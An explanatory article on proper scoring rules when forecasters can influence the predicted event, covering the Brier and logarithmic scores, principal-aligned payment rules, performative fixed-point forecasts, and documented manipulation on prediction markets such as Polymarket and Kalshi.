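# Proper scoring rules when the forecaster can influence the outcome

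## What proper scoring rules guarantee, and the assumption behind the guarantee

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. If a forecaster reports a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the formula computes her score from that number and whether it rains. If a principal pays her according to the score, the formula also affects which number she has reason to report. Under a *proper* scoring rule, no report gives her a higher expected score than the probability she actually believes.

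That guarantee requires that neither the forecast nor the forecaster affect the event. Rain easily meets this condition, but a bank run, an epidemic or a product's launch date may not. When the condition fails, a rule that is proper by the textbook definition can reward the forecaster for a false report or for tampering with the event. Since at least 2009, economists and computer scientists have studied these failures and designed payments meant to restore the incentive to report honestly.

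The subject began with weather forecasting. According to Border's lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, W. E. Cooke started attaching rough probabilities to forecasts in Western Australia in 1905, and an American colleague objected that the public wanted its forecasts in "unequivocal terms". The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a formula for grading such probabilities in 1950. Six years later, the computer scientist John McCarthy treated grading as a question of payment. In a letter about that work, McCarthy (1981) described his first problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities.

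### Honest reporting as the best reply

Take an event that either happens or does not. The forecaster reports a probability p, and her own probability is q. Write S(p, 1) for her score if the event happens and S(p, 0) for her score if it does not. Her expected score is the average of the two, weighted by what she believes:

S(p, q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0)

Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting p when the forecaster believes q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if the honest report has a strictly higher expected score than every other report.

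Properness alone is a weak requirement. Border points out that a constant payment satisfies it, since every report then earns the same as the truth. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, a tutorial by Wang and Yu (2026), gives a less trivial example. Someone has to cross a campus. Riding is worth 4 in any weather, and walking is worth 10 if the sky is clear and 2 if it snows, so walking is better as long as the chance of snow is below 75%. Suppose the traveller follows the forecast and pays the forecaster the value of the trip. The forecaster then has no reason to lie, but if she believes the chance of snow is 20%, she earns just as much by reporting 5% or 60%. To learn the probability she actually believes, the principal needs a strictly proper rule.

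The Brier score is one. It is minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome: −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not. (Many authors drop the minus sign and treat the score as a penalty.) For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected score is

S(p, 0.7) = −0.7(1 − p)² − 0.3p² = −p² + 1.4p − 0.7 = −(p − 0.7)² − 0.21

The square vanishes at p = 0.7 and costs her something everywhere else. An honest 70% earns −0.21 on average, an exaggerated 90% earns −0.25, and a claim of certainty earns −0.30. The same steps with a general belief q give

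S(p, q) = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

Without the square, the rule would no longer reward honest reporting. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability p. If the principal penalizes her by the plain gap, which is 1 − p when the event happens and p when it does not, her expected score is −0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p, or 0.4p − 0.7. This rises all the way to p = 1, so she does best by reporting certainty. Wang and Yu list the plain gap as the rule that elicits the median of a quantity, and the median outcome for an event with a 70% chance is that it happens.

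The other standard choice is the logarithmic rule, which gives a score of ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. With a belief of 70%, the expected score is 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7, where its slope 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p) is zero. The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0 or 1. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% rather than 1% scores about 0.02 lower under the Brier score and 2.3 lower under the logarithmic rule. If she gave it zero, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that the logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

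All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected score. If she is risk-averse, she may move her report towards 50% to reduce the difference between her two possible payments. A principal who knew her utility function could correct for this by adjusting the payments, so theorists usually assume she is risk-neutral.

### One convex curve behind every proper rule

Strictly proper rules are plentiful, and they all have the same shape. In the binary case, a rule is proper if and only if there is a convex function G with

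S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

and strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex. (Where G has a kink, any slope that keeps the line below the curve can stand in for the derivative G′.)

On a graph, G is a bowl-shaped curve over the interval from 0 to 1, and reporting p selects the straight line tangent to the curve at p. The line's height at 1 is the forecaster's score if the event happens, and its height at 0 is her score if it does not. Its height at any q in between is her expected score if she believes the probability is q. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents, so the highest tangent at q is the one that touches the curve there, and she selects it by reporting q. Conversely, every proper rule gives a convex G. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in q. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster always gets the highest of these lines at q, and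 the maximum of a collection of straight lines is convex.

For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). Its tangent at 50% is flat at a height of −0.25, so a report of 50% scores −0.25 whether or not the event happens. The tangent at 90% rises from −0.81 at p = 0 to −0.01 at p = 1. These are the scores for a report of 90% when the event doesn't happen and when it does.

Border finds Brier's own argument for this result "hard to follow" and reports that McCarthy stated the general theorem in 1956 without a proof. McCarthy recalled in his letter that a reader named Gleason had found an error in the paper, affecting the case of only two possible kinds of weather, and that he had by then lost interest and never understood what was at issue. Leonard Savage built the idea into a theory of subjective probability in 1971. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) used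 convex analysis to extend McCarthy's characterisation to forecasts of continuous quantities. Most authors now cite the general version in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which appeared in a journal in 2007. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) treats that version as the complete one.

### The reward for predictability

Setting p = q in the formula gives S(q, q) = G(q), so G(q) is the score an honest forecaster expects when she believes the event has probability q. Under the Brier score, she expects −0.25 when q is 50%, −0.09 when it is 90% or 10%, and 0 when she is certain. The logarithmic rule follows the same pattern, with −0.69 at 50% and −0.33 at 90%.

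These differences arise even between forecasters who are equally truthful and equally well informed, because the one with the more predictable event scores higher. Border's example is the weatherman in the film *L.A. Story*, who gets his forecasts right days in advance because the weather in Los Angeles is always perfect. Meteorologists have "skill scores" that try to separate a forecaster's ability from the difficulty of her problem.

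No strictly proper rule can remove this predictability reward by making G flat, because a strictly convex function cannot be constant. The principal can only tilt G, by adding a payment that depends only on the outcome. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) includes such payments in its statement of the standard rules, and they do not affect the incentive for honesty. For example, adding a bonus of 1 to the Brier score whenever the event happens changes G(q) to q². The rule is still strictly proper, but honest forecasters now earn most on events that are certain to occur and least on events that are certain not to.

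The principal also wants G to be curved, because the curvature rewards the forecaster for doing research. Suppose she starts at 50% and can run a study that will move her to 90% or to 10%, with equal chances. She expects a score of −0.25 without the study and −0.09 with it, so the study raises her expected score by 0.16. In Wang and Yu's general formula, the gain from information is the average of G over her possible later beliefs, minus G at her present belief. This gain is never negative when G is convex. McCarthy had earlier considered a weatherman who could run experiments at a cost to himself, and wanted a payment that would lead him to run the ones the principal would have chosen.

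The predictability reward is useful, and it is harmless as long as the forecaster cannot influence the event. In the Brier formula, it is the second term, −q(1 − q). Her report p appears only in the first term, −(p − q)², so the predictability reward gives her no reason to change her report. The first term without its minus sign is the divergence, which is how much a misreport lowers her expected score beyond the effect of the event's own uncertainty.

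### McCarthy's assumption and two ways to break it

McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in his 1956 paper. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote it as assumption (iv), with their own term in brackets: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". They add that most later work makes the same assumption without mentioning it. The assumption allows the algebra to hold q fixed while the forecaster varies p.

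The assumption that the forecaster doesn't influence the outcome can fail when she acts to change the event's probability. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied this case in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. Chen and Kash describe one of its examples, in which employees who bet on when their company will launch a product may be able to delay the launch. Suppose a member of the project team is paid by the Brier score and thinks a delay is 50% likely, so an honest report earns her −0.25. If she can quietly stall the work until a delay is 90% likely, and then reports 90%, she expects −0.09. The rule still elicits her true belief, but it also gives her a reason to delay the launch. In general, a forecaster who can choose among actions that give the event different probabilities q will compare G(q), her expected score from an honest report, minus whatever she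 loses by taking each action. She will then report truthfully. The same incentive can reward useful effort as well as sabotage.

The assumption can also fail when the expert does nothing except report. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, so a high probability makes a run more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Boeken and colleagues mention forecasts of rising Covid-19 cases, which lead policymakers to impose social distancing and so help to prevent the cases. Sometimes the report affects the outcome through the principal's own decision. In Chen and Kash's example, a company asks an expert how likely each of three marketing campaigns is to reach a sales goal, then picks a campaign based on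 the answers. Even if the expert has no interest in marketing, her answers influence which campaign will determine her score. Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that an expert paid for accuracy therefore gains by steering the principal towards more predictable actions.

Influence by report is harder for the theory to handle than influence by action, because the report itself affects the event. The saboteur chooses both an action and a number, and the number can still be true. The newspaper's forecaster chooses only a number, which has to describe the event while also influencing it.

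Oesterheld and colleagues model the forecaster's influence on the outcome by replacing the fixed belief q with an influence function f. For each report p, f(p) is the probability she assigns to the event once she has reported p. She knows f, but the principal does not. Because f describes her beliefs rather than the world, it averages over anything else she is unsure about, such as how many people read the newspaper. The classical theory is the special case in which f is constant. A commenter on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes that honesty for a constant f is the definition of strict properness.

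For the bank, their function is f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). A published forecast of 30% leaves a run about 25% likely, and one of 80% makes it about 82% likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% come out exactly right, which makes them fixed points of f. The expected Brier score is now

S(p, f(p)) = −(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p))

and the report appears in both terms. At the three accurate forecasts the first term is zero, so only the predictability reward separates them: 60% earns −0.24, while 10% and 90% earn −0.09 each. A forecaster who wants the highest score therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, accurate as it would be, and the Brier score gives her no reason to prefer the 10% chance of a run to the 90% one.

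## When the forecaster can act on the event

The newspaper's forecaster influences a bank run only through the number she publishes. An employee who forecasts her own team's deadline can also speed up the work or stall it. A strictly proper rule still keeps her report honest, so only her conduct is in doubt. She chooses the probability q that maximises

G(q) − c(q)

where G(q) is the predictability reward and c(q) is what it costs her to give the event that probability.

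Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports 50% for an event with a 50% chance scores −0.25. If preventing the event would reduce her payoff by 0.10, she prevents it, reports 0%, scores a perfect 0 and ends up with −0.10. If she could make the event certain for a reduction of only 0.05, she would do that instead and report 100%. Both actions earn the same score, so whether the principal gets a success or a failure depends only on which action reduces her payoff less.

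Because G is convex, she also prefers large interventions to small ones. Moving the probability away from 50% by d, in either direction, raises G by d², so a shift of 10 percentage points gains her 0.01 and a shift of the full 50 points gains her 0.25. If her costs grow in proportion to the shift, she either leaves the event alone or makes its outcome certain.

A principal who checks only the forecaster's accuracy will not detect her influence on events and will think she is an excellent forecaster, because the events she calls certain happen and the ones she calls impossible do not.

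The forecaster may also get the chance to act after she has reported. Suppose she honestly reports 20%. She scores −0.04 if the event doesn't happen and −0.64 if it does, a difference of 0.60. If she then finds a way to prevent the event, using it raises her expected score by 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. If she had found it before reporting, she would have gained 0.16, because she could also have reported 0%.

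### Rules under which the bad outcome never pays more

Shi and colleagues looked for payments that remove this incentive. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives forecasters no reason to take actions that are undesirable for the principal. Besides the product launch, their examples include a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which might encourage terrorism. The US Congress shut down a proposal for such markets because of this worry, according to *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019). *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that the principal in this setting only observes what happens and pays, and does not use the forecasts to choose between options.

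Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper rules that are principal-aligned. When there are only two outcomes, a proper rule is aligned exactly when its convex curve G never slopes downward as a function of q, the probability of the outcome the principal prefers. An undesirable action lowers q, so if G sloped downward anywhere, the forecaster could gain by taking such an action.

Both possible payments for a report p lie on the tangent to G at p, so the slope of G there equals their difference, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0). The condition on the curve therefore requires that, for every report, the good outcome pay at least as much as the bad one. This protects the principal both before and after the forecaster reports.

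The Brier score fails the test, because its G slopes downward below 50%. The curve G(p) = p², which belongs to the Brier score with a bonus of 1 for the good outcome, passes. The tangent formula turns it into these payments:

S(p, 1) = p² + 2p(1 − p) = 2p − p² if the good outcome occurs

S(p, 0) = p² − 2p · p = −p² if it does not

| Report | Brier, good outcome | Brier, bad outcome | Aligned, good outcome | Aligned, bad outcome |
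|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.04 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | 0.99 | −0.81 |

The bonus now gives the forecaster a reason to help the project succeed as well as to report honestly. If success has a 50% chance, an honest report is worth 0.25 to her. Wrecking the project would reduce that to 0, and making success certain would raise it to 1.

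The smallest bonus that works for the Brier score is 1, because its G has a slope of −1 at p = 0. No fixed bonus works for the logarithmic rule, because the slope of its G, ln(p/(1 − p)), falls without limit as p approaches zero. A forecaster who gives success a 0.1% chance scores 6.9 more from failure than from success, and the difference grows as that chance gets smaller.

When there are more than two outcomes, an aligned rule can give the principal less information. Suppose a product launch can be on time, late or cancelled, and these outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to her. One forecaster gives them probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and another gives 40%, 20% and 40%. Both forecasts give an expected value of 0.5. If the forecasters can take any action at all, an aligned rule has to give both the same expected score for honesty. Otherwise the forecaster with the lower score could gain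 by changing the launch so that its probabilities were close to the other forecaster's but its expected value was slightly lower. G can therefore depend only on the expected value. The forecaster then has a strict incentive to report the launch's expected value honestly, but no strict incentive to be honest about its risk.

Shi and colleagues extend their model to a principal whose utility is uncertain and to forecasters who can take only certain actions, and obtain a richer characterisation. The launch example shows why a limit on actions can help. Suppose the forecaster can only do damage, by making an on-time launch late or a late one fail. The rule then only needs to pay at least as much for a better outcome as for a worse one, whatever the report. The principal can take a strictly proper quadratic rule for three outcomes and add a large enough bonus for each step up the ranking. She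 then recovers the full forecast, and she only needs to know the order of the outcomes to set the bonuses, not their exact values.

### Why alignment costs more with more forecasters

The overpayment result of Shi and colleagues is roughly that, with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that is not aligned. The comparison must hold both mechanisms to the same standard for motivating forecasters, because a principal can always save money by shrinking every payment.

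In a later correction to the paper, Shi and colleagues define that standard. A lazy forecaster could always give the same dummy report. A rule *provides incentive c* if, for every possible dummy report, there is some belief under which she would score at least c better by reporting honestly. The Brier score provides an incentive of 0.25, because the safest dummy report is 50%, and a forecaster who is certain of the outcome would score 0.5² = 0.25 better by reporting honestly. The version with the bonus provides the same incentive.

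The *market scoring rule*, which the economist Robin Hanson designed, helps to explain the factor of n. Forecasters report in turn, and each is paid the score of her report minus the score of the report before hers. The intermediate scores cancel in the total, so the principal pays the final score minus the initial one, however many people take part.

The bonus for the good outcome cancels too. Suppose the market uses the aligned rule from the table and someone lowers the forecast from 60% to 20%. She gains 0.32 if the project fails and loses 0.48 if it succeeds, so she is 0.80 better off if it fails. Anyone who lowers the forecast does better if the project fails, whatever strictly convex G the principal picks. To restore alignment, the principal has to promise a separate bonus for success to everyone who might lower the forecast. The total cost then grows with the number of forecasters,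 while the cost of the original market does not.

### Trading more than once

A forecaster who reports several times may have a reason to lie in the early rounds. Suppose Alice alone decides whether a project succeeds, and a market that pays differences in Brier scores stands at 50%. If she abandons the project and moves the forecast straight to 0%, she earns 0.25. She can do better by first raising it to 90%. Her colleague Bob takes this as a sign of her commitment and raises it to 100%. Alice then abandons the project and lowers the forecast to 0%. She loses 0.56 on her first report and gains 1 on her second. Her total is 0.44, and the extra 0.19 comes from Bob's loss.

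Di and colleagues studied how costs outside the market affect such behaviour. In their model, two employees, Alice and Bob, work on a project for several rounds. In each round, they choose high or low effort and then report a forecast in a market that pays by the quadratic rule. The project's chance of success is the share of high effort over all rounds, weighted by how much each employee matters. High effort also has a cost or a reward outside the market, for example through the employer's pay.

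Di and colleagues solved the model for two and four rounds. Neither employee works hard when high effort brings a net loss, and both do when it brings a net reward. They report truthfully in both cases. If effort makes no difference to their pay outside the market, they may not always work hard and may not report truthfully. The favourable results hold for any initial market forecast, as long as the outside costs stay within a certain range.

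This offers an employer limited reassurance, because even in the favourable cases employees only behave as they would have without the market, and those who would have loafed still loaf. The model also assumes that each employee thinks the other is not planning ahead, and that the employer rewards effort at the end of each round, so it doesn't describe an employer who notices poor work only months later.

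Votes raise a similar problem. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das model a market whose traders can directly affect the outcome, though some of the people who decide it may not trade. As Di and colleagues describe the model, the vote takes place after trading ends. People who stayed out of the market vote honestly, but traders may vote according to their positions. For example, students who bet on an instructor's rating can also help set it through their evaluations.

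*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company market in which traders bet on whether a project will meet its deadline. The traders start with different beliefs, and each can spend money or effort to raise or lower the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). In equilibrium, each trader works toward the outcome they bet on, so the two sides' efforts partly cancel out, and the part that cancels is wasted.

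The offset is usually incomplete. With two equally risk-averse traders, the net effect pushes the project's chances towards 50%, raising them when the market price is below 50% and lowering them when it is above. This is because a given change in log-odds changes the probability most near 50%. Adding 0.5 takes a 50% chance to 62%, but a 10% chance only to 15%. When the price is low, the optimist's belief is closer to 50% than the pessimist's, so she expects her effort to change the project's chances more and works harder. A single forecaster with a Brier score would instead push the project's chances towards 0% or 100%.

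In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the price can still serve as a probability once it reflects everyone's manipulation. They attribute this result to a convenient assumption about attitudes to risk, and expect the price to be generally biased without it. They also assume that no trader tries to move the price, and they leave it to others to measure how much manipulation occurs in practice.

### Manipulated outcomes on public exchanges

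Some of that evidence now comes from Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that their combined monthly volume rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. Such an exchange cannot make all its traders want the same outcome, because whenever one trader bets on an event, another bets against it. It has to make interference difficult or punish it.

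On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of two prediction exchanges had bet on which words would come up during the call, and Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the market at $84,000. Armstrong said he did it spontaneously after someone on his team posted a link. DL News reported that nearly all the money was on Kalshi, one of the exchanges, and that it was unclear whether Armstrong or his employees had placed bets. Coinbase said its internal controls bar staff from markets about the company. The episode shows that the subject of a market could settle it with one sentence, but there is no evidence that Armstrong did so for profit.

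The evidence of a financial motive is stronger in Paris, where Polymarket settled bets on the day's highest temperature by a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. The readings jumped by 4 degrees Celsius on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5 degrees on the evening of 15 April. The second jump, from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees, took 12 minutes and came after the temperature had started to fall, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The contracts had attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and the volume on each day was more than double the usual. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, reported that one user won $14,000 on the first date and one won $20,000 on the second.

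The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. NPR (2026) reported that a Polymarket trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Users of online forums suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but by late April the authorities had not established the cause. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport on 19 April.

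If someone did heat the sensor, they changed the measurement without changing the weather. That is enough to win a bet, since the exchange pays on the recorded outcome. The Straits Times also mentions an Israeli journalist who says Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes. A scoring rule has the same weakness if the forecaster can influence the record that determines her score.

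Dai and colleagues provide much more systematic evidence from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which started on 12 February 2026. It paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the beginning. A trader who held the contract could try to win by buying or selling Bitcoin in the last few seconds. After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the ten seconds before each close. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract's odds were nearly even as in other periods. Part of the price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, which would be unusual if traders were acting on real news.

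Dai and colleagues tested whether the pushes affected the results by examining about 1,600 periods that ended with exceptionally heavy trading. In ordinary periods, a side priced at a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time. When a late push went against it, it lost 34% of the time. The researchers identified 821 accounts that profited in the suspect periods and attributed $8.2 million in profits to them over two months, while retail traders lost $7.6 million.

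Dai and colleagues selected these accounts by their profits, so the data do not directly show what the owners intended. An innocent explanation is that the traders were hedging, using Bitcoin to offset the risk of their contracts. The researchers reject this explanation because the pushes also came when a contract was almost decided and little risk remained to hedge, and because they came in one burst instead of building up over the five minutes.

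A change to the contract provides further evidence. In August 2026, Polymarket stopped settling on the price at a single instant and began using an average, which from 14 August covered the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push could then move the settlement price only a sixth as far. The researchers flagged 921 accounts in the 79 days before the change, and these accounts made $7.4 million in the suspect periods during that time. Over 79 days afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000. Polymarket made manipulation unprofitable by raising the cost of moving the outcome, without needing to identify the manipulators.

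Exchanges can't settle an election market on an average over the last 60 seconds, so they rely on bans and surveillance. Kalshi fined Kyle Langford, a former candidate for governor of California, $2,200 and banned him for five years for betting on himself to win. It described him as "a direct decision maker" for that market, according to KIOS's *Kalshi reveals insider trading case against editor for MrBeast* (2026). By the logic of principal-aligned rules, his bet was less worrying than a bet against himself, because it gave him more reason to campaign rather than a reason to lose. Kalshi bans candidates from making any trade on their own race, so it doesn't have to judge whether a particular bet gives them a reason to win or lose.

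Kalshi penalised several more candidates in April 2026. By late October, Polymarket had investigated dozens of bets related to the US midterm elections and referred at least two cases to the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). Kalshi introduced a system to block campaign staff who appear in federal election records, but one staff member told NPR they had found a way around it. France went further in July 2026, when its gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*, 2026).

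Many of the cases that regulators pursue concern inside knowledge, which is a different offence from changing the outcome. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged the soldier Gannon Ken Van Dyke over bets that made him nearly $410,000 on the operation that captured Venezuela's president. CoinGeek's *Prediction markets under fire as insiders game the system* reports that the regulator's complaint describes him as "involved in the planning and execution" of the operation, so he could in principle also have influenced the outcome. The charges concern his use of confidential information, and he has pleaded not guilty.

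### Managers who forecast their own earnings

Company managers can face the same temptation without a betting market. Many publish a forecast of their firm's profit, and a miss can damage their reputation or lead to shareholder lawsuits. They also have some control over the profit they report, because the accounts contain estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay.

In *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management* (1999), Ron Kasznik tested whether managers use this freedom. He found that firms that would otherwise have missed their own earnings forecasts tended to make accounting choices that raised reported profit. The evidence is indirect because researchers have to estimate what a firm's accounts would normally look like and attribute any difference to the managers' discretion. An error in the estimate can therefore look like manipulation.

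Companies would not necessarily manipulate their earnings less if they stopped forecasting. In *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management*, Call, Chen, Miao and Tong (2014) found that firms that issue quarterly forecasts manage their earnings less than firms that do not. This finding and the earlier one can both be true if companies that choose to forecast are more candid in general but still adjust their accounts when they are about to miss a forecast.

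A manager's incentive also differs in one way from that of someone forecasting a yes-or-no event. If her penalty is the squared gap between forecast and profit, she does best when the two are equal, however large or small the profit. She does not need to push profit to an extreme, and a small accounting adjustment may be enough to make it match her forecast.

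## What an honest forecast is when the forecast moves the event

Normally, a forecaster is honest if she reports the probability she believes. When her report changes that probability, she could report either what she believed before publishing or what she believes afterwards. In the bank example, publishing a forecast of 30% makes the probability of a run about 25%. If the forecaster knows this, she also knows that her forecast of 30% will be wrong once people read it.

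Oesterheld and colleagues therefore count a report as honest when it is a fixed point, where f(p) = p, because only then does it match the forecaster's belief after she has made it. They argue that a depositor can conclude nothing from a report that may differ from f(p) by any amount, since the real chance of a run could be much higher or lower than the published one. Depositors read the forecast only after the newspaper has published it, so f(p) is the probability they need.

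One way to test a forecast against this standard is to imagine asking the forecaster again after publication, this time in private. Her second answer can't influence anything, so a strictly proper rule leads her to give her current belief, f(p). She repeats her first answer only if it was a fixed point. Researchers call such a forecast *performatively stable*.

Oesterheld and colleagues also call fixed points "self-fulfilling", a broader use of the term than the everyday one. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is a fixed point, because the sun rises whatever anyone forecasts. In everyday usage, a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if making it helped bring the event about.

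### The probability if nobody had spoken

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) defines an honest forecast by the forecaster's belief about q, the event's true probability before anyone forecasts it. In Chan's model, the user wants to know q, and any other report counts as manipulation.

Chan considers two ways in which a forecast might change the probability. The first is drift, where the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast:

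f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, with α between 0 and 1

A forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. If the forecaster reports the original probability q, then f(q) = q, so q is also a fixed point. When α is below 1, it is the only fixed point, and the two standards agree.

They disagree in Chan's second model, reversion, where a confident forecast makes the result less certain. If a forecaster calls an election nearly won, some of the favourite's supporters may stay at home. The formula is

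f(p) = 0.5w + (1 − w)q, with w = 4(p − 0.5)²

Suppose the leading candidate has an 80% chance of winning before any forecast is published. Publishing 80% lowers her chance to 69%, while publishing 73% lowers it to 73%. Under Chan's standard, the honest report is 80%, even though the forecaster knows that publishing it will make it 11 points too high. The fixed-point standard instead treats 73% as honest, although her chance becomes 73% only once that forecast is published.

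If the principal keeps the forecast to herself and does not act on it, the choice of standard makes no difference, because f is then constant. Once she publishes it, the original probability becomes hard to check. Candidates with a published forecast of 80% would win only 69% of the time, so a forecaster who always reported q correctly would look overconfident. The original probability may also be hard to define. If a newspaper forecasts a bank's prospects every week, depositors could take a missing forecast as a warning, so withholding the forecast would not provide a neutral baseline.

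Chan acknowledges part of this difficulty. If every possible report changes the probability, the expert can't avoid influencing the event, so the natural question is which influence is best for the user.

The original probability is still useful to someone deciding whether to intervene. A health official considering social distancing wants to know what would happen without it, but a fixed-point forecast already includes her response. A conditional forecast gives her this information more directly, with a separate probability for each action she might take.

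### Whether an accurate forecast exists

A standard of honesty is of little use if no report can meet it. If people react to forecasts about themselves, perhaps no social scientist can make a correct public forecast. Economists took up this problem in the 1950s, after the sociologist Robert Merton drew attention to self-fulfilling prophecies.

Two papers from 1954 argued against this conclusion. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon considered election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains their shared argument in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*.

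Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a high price, so that the price at harvest is 12 − P/2 dollars, where P is the price they expect. Without a public forecast, they expect $6, so a forecaster who keeps her prediction private should predict $9. If she announces $9 and the farmers believe her, they plant more and the price is $7.50. If she announces $8 and they believe her, the price is $8, as she predicted.

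If a forecaster announces a price P, the price that follows is some function R(P), so the forecast is correct only if R(P) = P. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that such a P exists if R is continuous and bounded. They concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting lie in making a correct private prediction in the first place.

Even when a correct announcement exists, the forecaster can find it only if she knows how farmers respond to prices and how much they believe her. If they only half believe her and expect the average of her figure and their own estimate of $6, the correct announcement becomes $8.40. Announcing $8 would then lead to a price of $8.50. Palacio-Vera points out that real forecasters may never have this much information.

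Palacio-Vera's own model drops the assumption that forecasters know how far people believe them. It has two types of people, who revise their expectations after each mistake. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be crowded. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her. If everyone is a tracker, her main obstacle is getting people to believe her. If they believe her completely, she may be able to forecast correctly in public even when she couldn't in private, because people learn from her announcement what to expect of each other.

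For the probability of a single event, a fixed point exists whenever the influence function f has no jumps. On a graph of f, a fixed point is where the curve meets the diagonal line on which the probability equals the report. Since f gives probabilities, f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If it has no jumps, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere. With more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the same result.

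A second theorem, due to Banach, guarantees exactly one fixed point if any change in the forecaster's report changes the probability by at most a fixed fraction of that change, such as half. Two different fixed points would break this condition, because moving from one to the other changes the report and the probability by the same amount.

Damping also lets her find the fixed point by repeatedly replacing her forecast with the result it would produce. In the wheat example, where the farmers fully believe her, her forecast moves from $9 to $7.50, then $8.25, then about $7.88. Each step halves its distance from the fixed point of $8.

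Even without damping, there is only one fixed point if f is continuous and a higher forecast always makes the event less likely. The curve then crosses the rising diagonal once, however steeply it falls. f can have several separate fixed points only if it somewhere rises faster than the report does. This can happen in a bank run, where each depositor who withdraws gives others a reason to follow.

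### When every forecast is wrong

Boeken and colleagues give an example with no fixed point. Officials impose social distancing if and only if the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 50%. An outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, so it happens if the forecaster reports 50% or less and doesn't if she reports anything higher. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points, even though she knows exactly how the officials and the disease will behave. This situation is sometimes called the *prophet's dilemma*.

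Grunberg and Modigliani's result does not apply here because f is not continuous. It jumps from 100% to 0% just above a report of 50%, so it goes from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

The Brier score gives the forecaster a poor incentive in this case. She gets her best score, −0.25, by reporting exactly 50%, which lets the outbreak happen. A report of 51% would prevent the outbreak but score −0.26. Under Chan's standard, she would report 100%, since an outbreak is certain if she says nothing. This report would get the worst possible Brier score, −1, but it would prevent the outbreak, so the original probability is clearly the more useful warning here.

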